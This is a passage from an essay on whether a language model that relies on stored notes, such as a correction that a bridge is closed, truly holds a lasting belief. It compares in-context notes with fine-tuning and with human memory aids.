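The model has a lasting belief that the bridge is closed, judging by what it says and does, and the user no longer has to repeat the correction. Storing the fact in the weights wouldn't necessarily be better. All the standard methods of further training that Li and Goyal tested did about 30% worse than a system that always had the right article in its context. People also rely on calendars and address books, and we don't usually say someone has forgotten an appointment just because they had to look it up.

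The case against is that the model doesn't remember being corrected. It reads the note and reaches the same conclusion again, as any other model would. Sonnet 5 benefited from Mistral's notes without taking part in any of Mistral's conversations, which makes the notes look more like a manual than a memory. If someone deletes the note, the old belief returns in full. A person who loses a diary usually still remembers some of what was in it and has already changed other beliefs and habits to fit.

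Chalmers's view that beliefs belong to a thread of memory rather than to the weights could support either answer. A complete record of Monday's conversation would plausibly continue the thread on Tuesday. It is less clear whether a one-line note that the bridge is closed would.

The first answer is more useful to someone planning a route, because they need the model to avoid the bridge reliably. Frozen weights don't rule that out, but they mean the correction has to be saved, then found and believed again in every new conversation, while the outdated belief is there from the start.
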